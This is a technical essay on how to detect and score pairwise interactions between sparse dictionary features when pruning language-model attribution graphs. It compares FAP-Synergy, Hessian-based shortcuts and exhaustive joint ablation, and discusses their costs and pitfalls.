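If pruning reduces 3,000 features to 300, only 44,850 of the 4.5 million pairs (1%) remain. Another 810,000 pairs have lost one member, and 3.6 million have lost both. A researcher who looks for interactions in the pruned graph can't find those between the missing pairs, however strong the interactions are.

The problem is worse for long prompts, where Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively. The software starts from the output, computes the input edges of the most influential features found so far, and stops after a set number of features. It doesn't compute edges into the other features, so a screen for pairs that share a target can't use them.

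The obvious solution is to look for pairs before pruning and keep both features in any pair with a large measured interaction, whatever their influence. This would keep B in the example, but it takes minutes per prompt instead of seconds.

### Reranking features near the cut-off

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, limit pair measurements to features that narrowly miss being kept. They want to save money on explanations. Having one language model describe a feature and another evaluate the description costs about 2.35 cents. Their prompts activate an average of 4,188 features in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2 (2B), so explaining all of them would cost $98 or $122 per prompt, compared with $2.35 for 100 features.

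Their basic method, Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), is a form of first-order attribution for cross-layer transcoders. The score of feature $f$ at token position $t$ is

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big)^\top \nabla_{h_s(t)} L,$$

where $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in activation between the original and a corrupted prompt, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector that the feature writes at site $s$ per unit of activation, and the gradient measures how the metric $L$ responds to a change there. FAP keeps the $K$ features with the largest absolute scores.

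FAP-Synergy then adjusts the ranking near the cut-off.

1. Divide the candidates into a core of high-scoring features and a boundary group close to the cut-off.
2. For each boundary feature $b$, sample eight core features. For each partner $c$, measure $\mathrm{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$, where $M$ is how much of the metric the listed features recover.
3. Take the median of the eight results and divide it by the partners' median individual effect. If the answer is negative, set it to zero.
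4. Add three times this number to the feature's standardised FAP score, and keep the top $K$ features under the new scores.

The synergy formula is a pair interaction that assigns zero to the run with neither feature restored. Chen and colleagues use the word "recover", which suggests that they restore features to a corrupted run. If so, the background is the corrupted prompt, and the interaction can differ from the one at the original prompt.

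Taking the median makes the method insensitive to individual pairs. If a boundary feature has a synergy of 1 with one partner and 0 with the other seven, its median is 0 and its score doesn't change. For its score to rise, it needs positive synergy with about half of the sampled partners. FAP-Synergy therefore favours features that have synergy with many core features, and would probably miss one that is essential to a single partner.

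Chen and colleagues set negative values to zero so that a redundant feature's score never falls below its original attribution. But under a tight budget, keeping two copies of the same information may waste space, and one copy is dropped only if another feature's score rises above it.

### What the reranking gains

Chen and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the replacement model restricted to the kept features, which is 0 if the two match exactly. The next table gives the mean and spread of this divergence across prompts with 50 features on the IOI task (the sentences about John and Mary). Relevance patching is like FAP but uses modified rules for the backward pass.

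| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | 1.59 ± 0.69 | 1.29 ± 0.59 |
| FAP | 1.33 ± 0.60 | 0.91 ± 0.46 |
| Relevance patching | 1.32 ± 0.62 | 0.86 ± 0.43 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 ± 0.63 | 0.81 ± 0.37 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 ± 0.56 | 0.82 ± 0.42 |

FAP-Synergy lowers the divergence by 0.11 on Llama and 0.09 on Gemma, much less than the spread across prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the average improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is about 0.02. But the published spreads are for each method separately, so they don't show how many prompts had lower divergence with FAP-Synergy.

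It is less clear that the gain comes from the pair measurements. Patching one feature at a time, which uses no pair information, does slightly better than FAP-Synergy on Gemma. On a second task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the two methods tie on Gemma at 0.40, and FAP-Synergy is ahead on Llama, 0.74 to 0.78. A useful control would be to rerank the boundary features by their measured single effects and see how much of the gain remains.

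The gain also disappears quickly as the budget grows. At 100 features it is about 0.01 on IOI, and at 200 features FAP and FAP-Synergy perform equally well. At 400 or more, relevance patching has nearly the same divergence, and Chen and colleagues recommend the methods that need less compute. They chose the synergy weight of 3 and the size of the boundary group using 500 separate prompts and 100 features, where the best of 30 settings improved the divergence by only 0.001. That is a weak basis for choosing these values, and tuning at 50 features might find better ones.

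Chen and colleagues emphasise that FAP needs 75 features to match FAP-Synergy with 50. At 75, FAP reaches 1.22 on Llama and 0.81 on Gemma. They count the 25-feature difference as a one-third saving on explanations, or about 59 cents per prompt. The saving is smaller on a large dataset because many prompts share features. The pruned sets for all 2,000 prompts contain only 4,000 to 4,400 different features, which cost about $100 in total to explain.

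Fifty features also fall well short of a complete explanation, recovering only about a third of the original logit difference. Chen and colleagues call this recovered share faithfulness. On Llama, their text reports 0.30 for FAP, twice the 0.15 of relevance patching, but their table lists 0.27 for FAP and 0.30 for FAP-Synergy. On Gemma, the table lists 0.29 for FAP and 0.34 for FAP-Synergy, with spreads of about 0.4.

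FAP-Synergy kept features with slightly clearer descriptions. Clarity measures whether a language model can use a description to write texts that activate the feature. At 50 features, FAP-Synergy had the highest clarity in all four combinations of model and task, but it beat FAP by 0.004 to 0.032, which is less than the reported spreads of about 0.04.

The low-scoring features are individually weak, but together they matter more than Chen and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant, since a random selection needs about 4,000 active features to match FAP's best 100. But going from 100 to 800 features lowers FAP's divergence on Llama from 1.13 to 0.22.

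Single ablations would overlook most features. Chen and colleagues found that only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a measurable effect when patched alone, so the ranking of the rest was random. They attribute the lack of effect to redundancy between features. Rounding could also explain some of the zero effects, since an exact zero is surprising in a network with so many smooth parts.

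### A feature for the letter J

One of the features that FAP pruned but FAP-Synergy kept in Llama-3.2-1B responds to words starting with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". FAP had placed it just below the cut-off. It has a synergy of +0.156 with a layer-5 feature for given names, and seven other features have even stronger positive synergy with it. Having positive synergy with many features raises its median. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the spelling as evidence that the word is a name.

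That synergy may add little to an attribution graph. The J feature is in layer 0 and probably feeds the name feature, so part of the +0.156 could come from the ordinary edge between them unless the measurement clamps the name feature.

The J feature's strongest negative interaction, −0.375, is with a feature specifically for "Jacob". Its magnitude is more than twice that of the J feature's synergy with the name feature. Chen and colleagues interpret the negative interaction as redundancy.

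Reranking doesn't save every useful feature. In a prompt about Arthur and Ruby, one feature responds to the "and" between the two names. FAP and FAP-Synergy both keep this feature with a budget of 100 but drop it at 50, so the explanation loses the link between the names.

### The cost of using second derivatives

Chen and colleagues decided against second-order methods because computing a Hessian scales with the square of the number of features. The number of entries in the Hessian does scale this way, but the number of Hessian-vector products needed to compute them does not.

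The reported time for patching each feature separately is about 200 hours for 2,000 prompts on an A40 GPU, or roughly 12 forward passes a second. At that rate, if a Hessian-vector product takes as long as six to nine forward passes, as the JAX benchmark suggests, computing the full Hessian for Llama's 4,188 active features would take 36 to 54 minutes. Jointly ablating all 8.8 million pairs would take almost nine days.

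At that speed, full Hessians for all 2,000 prompts would take at least 1,200 hours, compared with 24 for FAP-Synergy, so Chen and colleagues had good reason not to compute them. But reranking needs columns only for the boundary features. One product takes about as much compute as the eight joint measurements FAP-Synergy makes for each boundary feature, and it estimates that feature's interactions with every other active feature instead of eight. It would miss interactions that depend on a threshold, so it would be better for choosing the eight partners than for replacing the joint measurements.

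### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Researchers faced the same choice around 1990, when they were pruning weights from small neural networks. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to delete the weights that would increase the training error least. Their network for reading handwritten digits had about 2,600 adjustable parameters, so its Hessian had some 6.5 million entries, which was too many to compute at the time. They kept only the diagonal. At the end of training the gradient is about zero, so the estimated cost of deleting weight $w_k$ is

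$$\tfrac12 H_{kk}\, w_k^2.$$

The sum of these estimated error increases predicted the actual error well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the prediction and the actual error diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing off-diagonal terms, which matter more as more parameters are deleted. Pruning an attribution graph usually removes about 90% of its nodes. Features aren't weights, so the 30% limit doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to trust a sum of single-feature effects when removing that many nodes.

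Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the full Hessian and called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. In every problem they tried, many off-diagonal entries were about as large as the diagonal ones. Suppose two weights each have a diagonal entry of 1, their off-diagonal entry is −0.9, and deleting them changes each by one unit in the same direction. Using only the diagonal entries, the estimated increase in error from deleting both is $\frac12 + \frac12 = 1$. Including the off-diagonal term reduces the estimate to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, because the effects of the two deletions nearly cancel.

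Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one weight at a time and adjusts the others to compensate. The cost of deleting weight $q$ becomes

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

In a nine-weight network for the exclusive-or function, deleting either the smallest weight or the one Optimal Brain Damage selected left a network that couldn't learn the function even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero. On three standard logic problems, Hassibi and Stork matched the accuracy of the previous best networks with only 10% to 38% as many weights.

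The results strongly support using off-diagonal terms, but part of the benefit comes from adjusting the remaining weights. A researcher who prunes an attribution graph can't change the remaining features to make up for the removed ones, because the graph has to describe the model as it is.

Choosing many items to remove at once is harder still, because the best set depends on all the pairs within it. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) treats this as a separate optimisation problem and reports that standard solvers struggle with it when a network has many parameters. Butler and colleagues could solve a similar problem for attention heads, but they had only 96 heads per group.

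### Adding a pair term to the graph

After choosing which pairs to keep, a researcher has to add them to a graph whose edges each have one source. One option is a pair node, which has edges from both features and an edge to the target or the metric. Another is a hyperedge, a single edge with two sources. Both store the same interaction value and leave the single effects unchanged. The interaction counts only if an ablation removes both features.

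The alternative is to split the interaction equally between the two features' own edges, which adds no new kind of object to the graph. The next table compares the options for three functions that all fall from 1 to 0 when both features are removed.

| Function | Single effects | Pair node or hyperedge | Single effects after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: $m_1m_2$ | −1 and −1 | +1 | −1/2 and −1/2 |
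| OR: $m_1+m_2-m_1m_2$ | 0 and 0 | −1 | −1/2 and −1/2 |
| Independent: $\frac12 m_1 + \frac12 m_2$ | −1/2 and −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 and −1/2 |

In every row, the entries add up to the correct joint effect of −1, with or without splitting. But splitting gives all three mechanisms the same entries, and it gives the wrong effect for ablating one feature of an AND or OR pair. Splitting is a reasonable way to rank features for pruning, since it credits both members of a redundant pair, but a poor way to show how the features work together.

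Pair nodes need to stay out of the sums that define the ordinary edges, because those edges account for a feature's input, while a pair node describes how the feature's output changes when inputs are removed. In the earlier example, A and B contribute 3 and 2 to C's pre-activation of 5. With a JumpReLU threshold of 4, their interaction on C's activation is $5 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 5$. Adding this interaction as a third input would bring the total to 10.

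Influence pruning can also keep a pair node but drop one of its features. If the pair node enters C with a weight of 5 and passes half of its influence to each feature, the 80% threshold keeps the pair node and A but still drops B. The software therefore needs a rule that keeps both features whenever it keeps their pair node.

A pair term can also show where two features interact. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* defines it for two edges that enter the same component. If interventions on the edges change the component's input by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the interaction is approximately

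$$\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. Two features that meet in several components get a separate term at each. The paper also turns every edge into a node of a second graph, so that a neural network can combine information from connected edges when predicting which ones belong to a circuit. Removing the links between these nodes lowered the median accuracy score from 0.946 to 0.926, where 1 is perfect. This is a small drop on semi-synthetic models, and it may have causes other than pair interactions.

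Kamath and colleagues have already added interaction terms for attention to attribution graphs. Their QK attributions belong to the head that carries an edge, not to the edge's target.

Some pairs don't need their own interaction term because their features can be ablated as a group. Ameisen and colleagues often find several features with similar roles and group them by hand into a supernode. For example, the supernode for producing a word that starts with D contains six features. Ablating all six together gives their joint effect in one run, including the 15 pairwise interactions within the group. This works well for redundant features, but the choice of groups is subjective.

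### Small terms that add up

The last decision is how small a pair term has to be before a researcher can drop it. Suppose each of the 4.5 million pair terms among 3,000 features is 0.00001 in size. No single one would show up in any experiment. If they all have the same sign, removing every feature triggers a total of

$$4{,}498{,}500 \times 0.00001 \approx 45,$$

which is far larger than a typical logit difference. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical size of the total is

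$$\sqrt{4{,}498{,}500} \times 0.00001 \approx 0.02.$$

Even a slight imbalance, with 51% of the terms positive and 49% negative, gives a total of about 0.9. Signs could easily agree in a real model, because a shared normalisation denominator or a metric that levels off can make many features look slightly redundant with one another.

The possible error from dropping pair terms also depends on how many features an experiment removes. Ablating ten features involves only 45 pairs, so the dropped terms add up to at most 0.00045. Ablating the 2,700 features that pruning discards involves 3.6 million pairs, and the dropped terms can add up to as much as 36. A graph that accurately predicts the effects of small ablations can therefore be badly wrong about large ones.

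A cumulative threshold, like the one for ordinary edges, doesn't solve this. Suppose 1,000 pair terms have size 0.1 and the rest have size 0.00001. The large terms add up to 100 and the small ones to 45, so keeping 98% of the total would mean keeping about 4.2 million small terms.

It is more practical to drop the small terms but record their sum. For a set $S$ of removed features, the sum of all the off-diagonal Hessian terms is

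$$\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i<j}} H_{ij} = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbf{1}_S^\top H\,\mathbf{1}_S - \sum_{i\in S} H_{ii}\Big).$$

One Hessian-vector product gives the first term in the brackets, and random probes can estimate the diagonal. Subtracting the Hessian entries for the kept pairs leaves the total for the dropped ones. If thresholds make the Hessian unreliable, the researcher can ablate the whole set in one run and compare the result with the prediction from the single effects and kept pairs. The difference also includes three-way and larger interactions. Attribution graphs already have error nodes, and one more node could hold this remainder.

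## Comparing shortcuts with exhaustive joint ablation

A pruned graph with pair terms can look complete while missing the strongest interactions. The most direct check is to ablate every pair in a set of features small enough to test fully, then compare the effects with the shortcut's results. No published study appears to have done this for the dictionary features of a language model, so nobody knows how much of the interaction structure these shortcuts recover. The test takes less than four minutes with 200 features.

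### Scoring a shortcut

The simplest score is recall of the top pairs. It takes the $K$ pairs whose measured interactions are largest in absolute value and gives the fraction that the shortcut selected. Recall means little without the number of pairs selected, because a shortcut that selects every pair scores 100%.

Recall also gives a huge interaction the same credit as one that barely makes the list. The share of squared interaction gives more weight to the larger ones. If $C$ is the set of selected pairs, it is

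$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in C} I_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}^2}.$$

Sign agreement is the fraction of selected pairs whose estimated and measured interactions have the same sign. It matters if the estimates are used directly in the graph, where a wrong sign would make a redundant pair look synergistic. If the shortcut only picks candidates for joint ablation, measured values replace its estimates, so sign errors don't matter.

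The remaining score is the prediction of unseen ablations. The researcher removes random sets of several features and compares the change in the metric with the sum of the single effects and pair terms. Single effects often explain most of the change, so a high overall score is weak evidence about the pairs. It is more informative to calculate the fraction of the remaining error that the pair terms remove,

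$$1-\frac{E_{\text{pairs}}}{E_{\text{single}}},$$

where $E_{\text{pairs}}$ and $E_{\text{single}}$ are the mean squared errors with and without pair terms.

A shortcut can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Suppose 200 features have no three-way effects, and one pair has an interaction of 3, 99 pairs have interactions of 0.2 each, and the remaining 19,800 pairs have interactions of 0.01 each. If an experiment removes all 200 features, the pair terms add up to $3 + 19.8 + 198 = 220.8$.

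| What the shortcut finds | Recall of top 100 | Squared interaction | Sign agreement | Predicted total (true value 220.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest pair | 1% | 60% | 100% | 3 |
| The 99 pairs of 0.2 | 99% | 27% | 100% | 19.8 |
| All top 100, signs reversed | 100% | 87% | 0% | −22.8 |
| All top 100, correct values | 100% | 87% | 100% | 22.8 |
| The average value, 0.011, for every pair | About 0.5% | About 0.5% | 100% | 220.8 |

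The last row assumes that the researcher picks 100 pairs at random, since all the estimates are equal. Giving every pair the same value predicts the total perfectly but identifies no mechanism, while finding all of the top 100 pairs misses 90% of the total. Recall is more useful for explaining how the model reached its answer, and the prediction score is more useful for estimating the effect of a large ablation.

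Real results show a milder version of this. Ma and colleagues fitted pair terms to random ablations of 16 features. On a number-comparison task with Gemma-3 4B, their fit ranked unseen ablations almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.989, but predicted the wrong direction of change for 10.7% of them. Many of those ablations probably hardly changed the metric, so these errors had little effect on the ranking.

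### Running the exhaustive test

With 200 features, there are 19,900 pairs. Ablating every pair, ablating each feature alone, and running the intact model once take 20,101 passes in total, or about 201 seconds at the assumed 100 passes a second.

1. Fix the metric, the replacement value, the numerical precision, and the rule for features downstream of an ablated one. The shortcut and the exhaustive test have to use the same choices.
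2. Run each shortcut and save its list of pairs before looking at any joint ablations.
3. Run the intact model, every single ablation and every joint ablation, and calculate all 19,900 interactions.
4. Ablate random sets of 3, 10 and 50 features for the prediction score, and report each size separately, because small pair terms matter more in large sets.
5. Calculate the four scores for each shortcut, and repeat on several prompts.

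The choice of the 200 features can determine the outcome. Taking those with the largest first-order scores would make any screen based on single effects look better than it is, because redundant features with small scores would be left out. A random 200 out of 3,000, however, would contain only 0.44% of the pairs, so if the prompt had 1,000 large interactions, the test would include about four of them. A reasonable compromise is to take half of the features from the top of the ranking and half from those that have small single effects but feed the same targets.

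On a small model, a researcher can run exhaustive joint ablation as well as the shortcuts. With 2,500 active features there are 3,123,750 pairs, which take about 8.7 hours at 100 passes a second. Clamping the downstream member of each pair would double the time. Without clamping, the test would take three days at roughly 12 passes a second, the rate implied by the timings that Chen and colleagues report for larger models. This is a lot for one prompt, but the researcher only has to do it once. The resulting table would take up 12.5 megabytes, and anyone could score a new shortcut against it without running the model again.

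### Sampling the pairs outside the candidate set

For larger sets, the random sample of unselected pairs in the screening budget limits how many large interactions the screen could have missed. If a fraction $q$ of the unselected pairs have large interactions, the chance that $n$ random pairs include none of them is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest fraction that is still plausible at 95% confidence,

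$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 random pairs contain no large interaction, the upper limit on the rate of large interactions is 1 in 1,000. Among 4.5 million pairs, that allows up to about 4,500. If the candidate set contained 500, the screen's recall could be between 10% and 100%. Showing that recall is at least 90% would mean limiting the missed interactions to about 55. This requires a sample of roughly 242,000 pairs with no large interactions, which takes 40 minutes. A single large interaction among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 4,500 to about 7,100. The researcher has to decide what counts as large before looking at the sample, because it is easy to move the threshold just above the biggest value afterward.

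Sampling more heavily near the screen's cut-off helps only partly. If the 100,000 pairs just below the cut-off are the most likely misses, finding no large interactions in a sample of 3,000 of them puts an upper bound of about 100 on the number in that group. But this doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the other 4.4 million pairs, which include those the screen missed completely, such as pairs with a threshold effect but a Hessian entry of zero.

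A random sample is even less useful for estimating the share of squared interaction. In the 200-feature example, one pair out of 19,900 holds 60% of the total, and a sample of 3,000 pairs would miss it 85% of the time.

### What can go wrong with the reference

#### Numerical noise

An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting four numbers that are often much larger than the result. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so rounding can change a logit of around 20 by up to 0.06. Four such errors can add up to 0.25 in the interaction, not counting rounding inside the model. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has steps eight times finer but a much smaller range. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), jointly ablating the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B overflowed float16, so the experiment used bfloat16 instead, which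 makes small interactions harder to measure. Using 32-bit arithmetic for the whole test is safer.

As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the metric with a linear function of the altered activation, which makes every interaction exactly zero. Fitting single effects then left at most about $10^{-13}$ of the total variance unexplained, so their masking and fitting code adds practically no error. This control skips the rest of the model, so a researcher should also repeat some ablations in different batches, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. If two runs of the exhaustive ablation share only 90 of their top 100 pairs, a shortcut with 90% recall may already be as good as the test can measure.

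#### The background

The shortcut and the exhaustive test also need to measure each pair against the same background, with the other features on or off in the same way. In the earlier example of an answer that depends on ten features, each pair has an interaction of 1 at the prompt but an average of 0.004 when a random half of the other features are off. A shortcut that correctly estimates the 0.004 would have very low recall against an exhaustive test that measures interactions at the prompt.

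Backgrounds other than all-on are still worth testing. A researcher could repeat the 200-feature test ten times, each time with a different random 10% of the other features off. That would take about 34 minutes and would show which interactions depend on the background. Covering every background is much harder. Butler and colleagues note that an existing framework for calculating interaction indices, most of which average over backgrounds, doesn't scale past about 20 features.

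#### Reconstruction error

The test also has to handle the dictionary's reconstruction error, usually by keeping it at its original value, as in the local replacement model. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) stores the error before each ablation so that the dictionary's mistakes don't change the features in the next layer.

Leaving out the reconstruction error can remove an interaction. Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 7 and receives 3 units from feature A, 3 from feature B and 2 from the error. With the error included, the total is 8 when both features are on and 5 when either is missing, so the target fires only when both are on. Without the error, the total is at most 6, so the target never fires and the interaction is zero.

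Holding the error fixed in a transcoder-based model leaves out part of the ablation's effect, because removing two features from the original model would also change the transcoder's error at later layers. To find out how much this matters, a researcher can subtract the two features' contributions from the original model's activations, recompute everything downstream, and compare the resulting interaction with the one from the replacement model.

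#### Compensation by later layers

Later layers sometimes compensate for an ablation, which can make unrelated features look redundant. Suppose A and B each add 1 point to the metric, and a later backup component can restore up to 1 lost point. The metric is 2 with both features on, 2 with either one ablated, and 1 with both ablated. The interaction is $2-2-2+1=-1$. If the researcher clamps the backup component at its original value, the four results are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 0.

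Both answers are correct, but the first describes what happens to the output, and the second describes how A and B work without the backup. A shortcut that holds attention patterns fixed can only match the second, so comparing it with an ordinary ablation test would count the backup's effect as the shortcut's error. Running the ablation test twice, once with later layers free to respond and once with them clamped, would separate the two.

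### When three features act together

Exhaustive pair tests should also score predictions made from the measured pair terms, because pair terms can't represent three-way effects. If the exact values remove only half of the remaining error, estimates of them are unlikely to do much better.

Across three models and three tasks, Ma and colleagues found that pair terms accounted for 34% to 69% of the variance that single effects missed in the earliest layer tested, and 71% to 86% in the latest. These figures are probably too low, because errors in fitting the pair terms count as variance that the terms don't explain. But they suggest that three-way and larger interactions are important for early-layer features, which attribution graphs include.

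The gap was also large when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 features, each from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Other researchers had selected these features to improve the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Single-feature effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including pair terms reduced this to 39%. This is one of the few tests that combine features from many layers, as an attribution graph does, but adding features at chosen strengths differs from ablating them, and accuracy is a coarse metric.

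Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured three-way effects directly in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. For each of eight sets of three dictionary features, Kendiukhov ablated all seven possible combinations and recorded the effects on features in a later layer. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had about 75% of the sum of their individual effects, and removing three had about 59%. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with the number of features removed.

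The pair results alone would predict even more redundancy. If every pair has a fraction $r$ of the summed effect, then adding up the single effects and pair interactions for three features gives

$$1 + 2(r-1) = 2r-1$$

of the sum, because each feature belongs to two of the three pairs. For $r = 0.75$ this is 50%, less than the measured 59%. The measured value is higher than the predicted one in all eight sets. The three-way interactions therefore seem to offset part of the redundancy between pairs, although this calculation uses averages over many target features and is only approximate.

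Kendiukhov also found almost no synergy. Only seven of 5,000 measured effects were larger than the sum of the single effects. The choice of feature sets weakens this evidence, because seven of the eight sets contained features from a single pathway, and features with similar functions are the most likely to be redundant. A search for features that are all necessary would have to test sets of features with different functions.

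Exhaustive testing of triples is practical for small sets. Two hundred features form 1,313,400 triples, which take 3.6 hours at 100 runs a second.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which uses a small number of exact measurements to correct the estimates for everything else. The method is designed for single components, but the same idea might work for pairs.

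On a single prompt, Guided-AP starts with a first-order estimate $g_i$ of each component's effect. The estimate's error is $e_i = \Delta_i - g_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the exact effect.

1. Rank the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure the exact effects of a few components from each group, 64 in total.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to every estimate that has no exact measurement.
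4. Spend the remaining 192 measurements on the components with the largest estimates, and use those exact values.

For example, if five measured errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, Guided-AP adds the median, 0.02, to the other estimates. The mean would be 0.116, almost entirely because of the 0.50 outlier.

On the 14,336 MLP neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time measuring the neurons with the largest estimates and leaving the rest uncorrected. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. On Gemma's IOI task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to get the average relative error below 1%, while exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds. But on subject–verb agreement, measuring just 32 neurons exactly reached that target in 0.4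 seconds, and on factual completion Guided-AP didn't reach it.

Zhang and colleagues also recomputed the model's final outputs in 64-bit precision, which cut the IOI improvement on Gemma from 17% to about 10%. The errors being compared were so small that 32-bit rounding had affected the result. Rounding could also affect measured interactions between dictionary features, which could easily be just as small and are each calculated from four runs.

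As a control, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correction from the components with the largest estimates instead of from a representative sample, and the error almost doubled on two of Gemma's three tasks. Similarly, a researcher who ablates only the top candidate pairs learns little about the errors in the rest of the table.

#### Reusing errors across prompts

Guided-AP can also learn the typical error in a component's estimates on one task and correct for it on later prompts. Zhang and colleagues took 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and tested the corrections on another 100. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error in estimates of a head's average effect by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI with Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors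 there may not have been typical.

The learned errors can also help choose what to measure on later prompts. A variant that learns from random Hessian-vector products instead of exact measurements reduced the average error by 11% in one setting, but lowered recall of the ten largest effects from 99.2% to 97.0%. Choosing measurements this way is worthwhile only for analyses of many prompts. With 16 measurements per prompt, the projected break-even points ranged from 1,900 to 24,000 prompts.

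Zhang and colleagues used Hessian-vector products to compare the combined size (root sum of squares) of each head's second-order terms with all other heads to the size of its own second derivative. For Qwen3-8B on the IOI task, the median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. If all of a head's pair terms were equal in size, a ratio of 77 would make each about 2.3 times as large as the head's own term. A method that corrects only the diagonal terms would omit most of this curvature when estimating a joint ablation. The ratio doesn't replace measuring the pairs, because it describes derivatives at the prompt and can be large simply because a head's own term is close to zero.

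#### What would have to hold for pairs

For pairs, the error would be the measured interaction minus the Hessian estimate or gradient difference. The correction for a single prompt helps only if the unmeasured errors mostly share a sign. If most pairs have no interaction and an estimate of zero, the median error is also zero and the correction changes nothing. The correction could help if, for example, a shared normalisation denominator makes nearly all pairs slightly redundant and the estimate misses this. Each pair's correction would be tiny, but over millions of pairs the corrections could greatly improve predictions for large ablations.

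Adding the same number to every estimate wouldn't improve recall, because it barely changes which pairs stand out. Threshold effects would also remain a problem. They cause large errors in only a few pairs, so they barely affect the median, and measuring the pairs with the largest estimates would miss any affected pair whose estimate is zero.

Learning across prompts requires the same pair of features to appear more than once. Attention heads are present on every prompt, but a dictionary feature is active on only some. If two features are each independently active on 10% of a task's prompts, both are active on 1% of them, so a set of fifty calibration prompts would contain the pair 0.5 times on average. Prompts built from a fixed template should repeat pairs much more often, provided that the researcher can match token positions between them.

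The 200-feature exhaustive test could settle most of this because it gives the error of every estimate. A researcher can then check whether the errors on one prompt share a sign and whether they recur on the next prompt.

### What published methods were checked against

Each method in the table has been tested in some way, but none has been compared against measured interactions for every pair of active dictionary features.

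| Method | What it was applied to | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians (Janizek and colleagues) | Inputs to a small network | Known pair interactions in an artificial function |
| Second-order correction (Zhang and Wang) | Attention heads, neurons and dictionary features | Exact patching of one component at a time |
| Guided-AP (Zhang and colleagues) | Attention heads and neurons | Exact patching of one component at a time |
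| *H-Sets* | Pixels | Fall in a classifier's performance after deleting the top-ranked pixels |
| SPEX (Kang and colleagues) | Words | The metric on 10,000 unseen random masks |
| ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues) | Words, sentences, image patches and attention heads | The metric on 1,000 unseen masks for text and images, and accuracy on held-out questions after pruning heads |
| Pair regression (Ma and colleagues) | 16 dictionary features at one layer and token | The metric on 128 unseen random masks |
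| FAP-Synergy (Chen and colleagues) | Cross-layer transcoder features | The original model's output, compared with the output using only the kept features |
| QK attributions (Kamath and colleagues) | Dictionary features that affect attention | Changes in the answer after altering features or attention heads |

The experiments that come closest to an exhaustive pair test on dictionary features are small. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suppressed all three pairs among three features and examined the model's text. Every pair broke the model's explanation of an engine, but so did each feature alone when suppressed at twice the strength. This comparison can't measure interactions because it doesn't include suppressing each feature alone at the strength used in the pairs.

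Kendiukhov individually ablated all 4,065 features of one Geneformer layer that were active often enough, which took 17.7 hours on 20 cells. His earlier study covered only 20 pairs. There are about 2,000 times as many pairs as features, so at the same speed, ablating every pair would have taken about four years on 20 cells, or 75 days on one.

Older work on individual neurons shows that joint ablation can reveal interactions that separate ablations miss. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing one unit from a small digit classifier improved its accuracy on one digit by 3.14 percentage points, and removing another improved it by 0.45 points. Removing both improved it by 5.16 points, and the interaction is the 1.57 points by which this exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

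Ma and colleagues ran 384 random masks for each prompt, but measuring the interaction of all 120 pairs of their 16 features at the prompt takes only 137 runs. Running all 65,536 possible masks would take about 11 minutes at 100 runs a second, and would give the exact interaction of every pair in every background, along with every three-way and larger effect among those features.
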